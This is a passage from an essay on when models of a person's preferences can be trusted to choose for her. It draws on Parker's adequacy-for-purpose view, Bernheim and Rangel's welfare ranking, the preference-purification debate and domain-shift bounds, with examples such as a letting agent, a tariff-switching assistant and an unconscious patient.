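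Parker holds that a model's adequacy depends on who uses it, how and in what circumstances, as well as on what it models. A model of a tenant's preferences that leaves out street noise may be adequate for an experienced agent, who knows where the nightclubs are and corrects for them. It becomes inadequate when his firm lets a program make the bookings, even though the tenant and the model are the same. Similarly, errors that cancel out when a model is used for one purpose may do serious harm when it is used for another that depends on only one of them.

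She also explains why evidence that a model works for one use may be weak evidence that it works for another. Modellers who simulate how radioactive material would spread from a reactor don't want to wait for a nuclear accident to test the simulation, but they can test it on other materials in other places. If those places are flat and the reactor stands among hills, a good result gives only weak support. Similarly, if a digital twin of a person answers survey questions about politics well, that is only weak evidence that it can choose the person's pension well.

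Climate scientists already judge models separately for different uses. According to *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), they gave some recent models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but did not do so when estimating some other variables.

Parker's view determines what reasons to trust a model have to be about, but it doesn't supply those reasons. Someone has to know the model's purpose to collect them. *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* (Wallis, 2026) uses a case from research on microbes to argue that adequacy can be a poor standard when the people who produce data are separate from those who use them. Preference models could easily run into this problem. A research team that collects 500 answers from a person can't check whether they are good enough for a bank that will use them ten years later.

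### Which choices count as evidence of a person's good

Accurately predicting Ana's choices isn't enough to choose what is good for her, because some of those choices may be poor evidence of it. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a rule for such cases that doesn't rely on hidden utilities. It describes each choice by the options available and by an "ancillary condition", a circumstance that may affect the choice but that an adviser regards as irrelevant to what the options are worth. Examples are the time of the decision and which option is the default. Option x ranks above option y if, in every situation that counts, the person never chooses y when x is available.

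In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, for example, students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had already received the mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up. If one student would value the mug at $3.12 in the first situation and $7.12 in the second, Bernheim and Rangel's rule would rank the mug above $3 and below $8, but would leave it unranked against amounts between $3.12 and $7.12.

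The ranking never runs in a circle, even if the person's choices do. Suppose x ranked above y, y above z, and z above x. Offered all three, she could not choose y, since x is available, or z, since y is available, or x, since z is available. But she has to choose one, so the circle is impossible. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that, of all rankings that never contradict a choice that counts, theirs leaves the fewest gaps. And if a person's choices are close to those of someone with an ordinary utility function, Bernheim and Rangel's ranking is close to the one given by that function. An adviser can therefore ignore small inconsistencies with little error.

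An adviser can narrow the gaps by disregarding choices made by someone who misunderstood what was on offer. Many American visitors to Britain look only to the left before stepping into the road, and some are hit by cars coming from the right, but nobody concludes that they wanted to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel call such choices suspect. They would accept many kinds of evidence for this, including the person's own account, a test of what she knew, or a brain scan. The choice made by the peanut shopper who noticed only one pack would also be suspect. Disregarding a choice can only add comparisons to the ranking or leave it as it was.

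This test doesn't help with Ana's television, because at eleven at night she understands perfectly well that she can go to bed. Suppose that in the morning she would choose an early night, but at eleven she chooses another episode. The rule leaves the two options unranked. Asking Ana which choice should count doesn't settle the matter, because she has to answer at a particular time, and in the morning she is just as far from the temptation as when she chose the early night. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that a choice between choices is one more choice. To give it priority, an adviser would need a higher-level choice, and so on without end.

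### Whether removing mistakes leaves a ranking behind

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object to a wider effort in economics to reconstruct what people would choose if they made no mistakes. They consider Bernheim and Rangel's approach similar. They argue that economists engaged in this effort picture each person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, without explaining how the inner agent reasons or why its preferences should be orderly.

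The main argument in "Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" is about Joe, an ordinary man who takes either cake or fruit in a cafeteria, whichever is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner is an imaginary man just like Joe, except that he has unlimited intelligence, memory, information and self-control. He knows everything about the health benefits of fruit and the pleasures of cake, but this may not settle which is better for him, all things considered. If it doesn't, he can follow his inclination to take whatever is at the front of the counter without making any error of reasoning. So Joe's choices may still depend on the display even after an adviser has removed every mistake.

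The objection is strong against anyone who claims to know whether Joe "really" prefers cake or fruit. It is weaker against Bernheim and Rangel's rule, which would leave the two unranked. Infante and colleagues accept that the rule works this way but find it rather unhelpful, because it gives no guidance in just the cases where people want advice.

In *The precision fallacy*, the philosopher Thoma (2026) supports the objection with another argument. Suppose a tenant wants a tasteful flat but has no exact idea of what counts as tasteful. Even if rationality requires her to have precise preferences, it follows only that she ought to make up her mind, not that she ought to do so in one particular way. So until she does, there may be no fact about which of two flats is better for her. Thoma thinks that approaches which allow gaps, including Bernheim and Rangel's, avoid the mistake of inferring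 that there must be one. Thoma (2021) had already defended their framework against Sugden's criticisms, and *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim 2021) also replies to them.

Infante and colleagues also describe a case where they accept calling some choices mistakes. In some markets, several companies sell the same energy at different prices, and customers who can't follow the complicated tariffs often fail to find the cheapest. These offers can be ranked objectively by price, and it is safe to assume that people prefer to pay less. There is no such ranking for choices between a mug and money, or between cake and fruit. An assistant that switches Ana to a cheaper tariff for the same electricity therefore has much better grounds than one that decides what she should eat, even if both predict her choices equally well.

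### Whether the modeller has to know the answer already

All these grounds for trust depend on the tenant's preferences in the new domain. Calculating the limit on regret requires knowing the model's error on the new options, and the audit requires her answers about them. λ depends on what she wants in the new domain, and an argument from invariance assumes that her tastes are the same there. So it seems the agent can certify a model for a domain only if he already knows her preferences in it, in which case he doesn't need the model. If he uses a second model to certify the first, the second also has to be certified.

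The audit answers this objection when the agent can draw samples from the domain. He has to know some of her preferences there, but he can learn from 300 answers how reliable the model is on billions of pairs he never asked about. The objection is stronger when he can't sample the options because they don't exist yet or he doesn't know what will come on the market.

The agent can then check whether models that fit the old data equally well disagree about the new district. In the suburbs, thresholds of 10, 11 and 12 euros all predict the tenant's choices perfectly. If a flat in the new district costs 11.50 euros for each extra square metre, it is too expensive under the first two thresholds but acceptable under the third. The agent learns, without asking the tenant, that his data don't determine whether she would want the flat. Similarly, a reward based on the spoon's distance from the mouth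 and one based on its position would have disagreed as soon as the spoon passed the patient's ear. Ben-David and colleagues' D formalises this check by comparing how often models disagree in the two domains.

If the models disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so the agent has a good reason to stop. Agreement is a weaker reason to continue, because the models could all be wrong. If one of them is correct in both domains, they are all correct wherever they agree, but the agent can't verify that condition from the old data. For example, if the tenant cares less about space when she lives near a park, the models fitted in the suburbs will still all predict that she would pay at least 10 euros for an extra square metre there.

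When the models disagree, the obvious step is to ask the tenant about the cases where they differ. If the agent knows that her threshold lies between 10 and 12 euros, three questions that each halve the remaining range narrow it to a quarter of a euro. Tien and colleagues likewise recommend asking for further judgements during learning, chosen to separate the features that matter from those that merely correlate with them.

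A few answers from the new domain can be given more weight than many from the old one. Ben-David and colleagues consider fitting a model by minimising a weighted average of its errors in the two domains, with weight α on the new one. This average differs from the error in the new domain by at most (1 − α) × (D + λ). In the example with the park, D and λ add up to 58 per cent, so an α of 0.9 reduces the possible difference to about 6 per cent. But a larger α also makes random errors in the few new answers matter more.

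The tenant can also supply what every model lacks. If she visits a flat on a Saturday night, she will hear the nightclub downstairs even if the agent's records don't mention it. If she then decides for herself, he no longer has to claim that he knew what she wanted. This makes asking her different from the other grounds for trust. When her preference was unsettled, as in Thoma's example, her answer gives the agent a decision of hers to act on, even though it doesn't report a preference she already had.

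Bernheim and Rangel's regress still applies to her answers, since the agent has to assume that some wordings of a question, and some times to ask it, are better than others. But her answers about two clearly described flats, given in daylight and without a deadline, are about as reliable as evidence of preferences can be.

Sometimes nobody can ask a person what she wants. Infante and colleagues discuss a proposal by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker for a doctor who has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's answers to an earlier survey about hypothetical risks. The doctor would fit prospect theory to those answers, remove the distortions of probability, and then decide by expected utility. For example, a patient might rate her present condition at 0.90 on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for full health. An operation has a 95 per cent chance of restoring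 her to full health and a 5 per cent chance of killing her. In the survey she treated a 5 per cent risk as if it were 15 per cent, so by her own answers the operation is worth 0.85 and she would refuse it. After the correction it is worth 0.95, so the doctor would operate.

Auditing the model's predictions can't settle which version is right, because both rest on the same answers and differ only on whether her fear of small risks is a mistake. Bleichrodt and his co-authors say that inconsistent answers do less harm if an interviewer asks the patient to reconsider them face to face. The interviewer could also ask her what she thinks of the correction, while she is still conscious.
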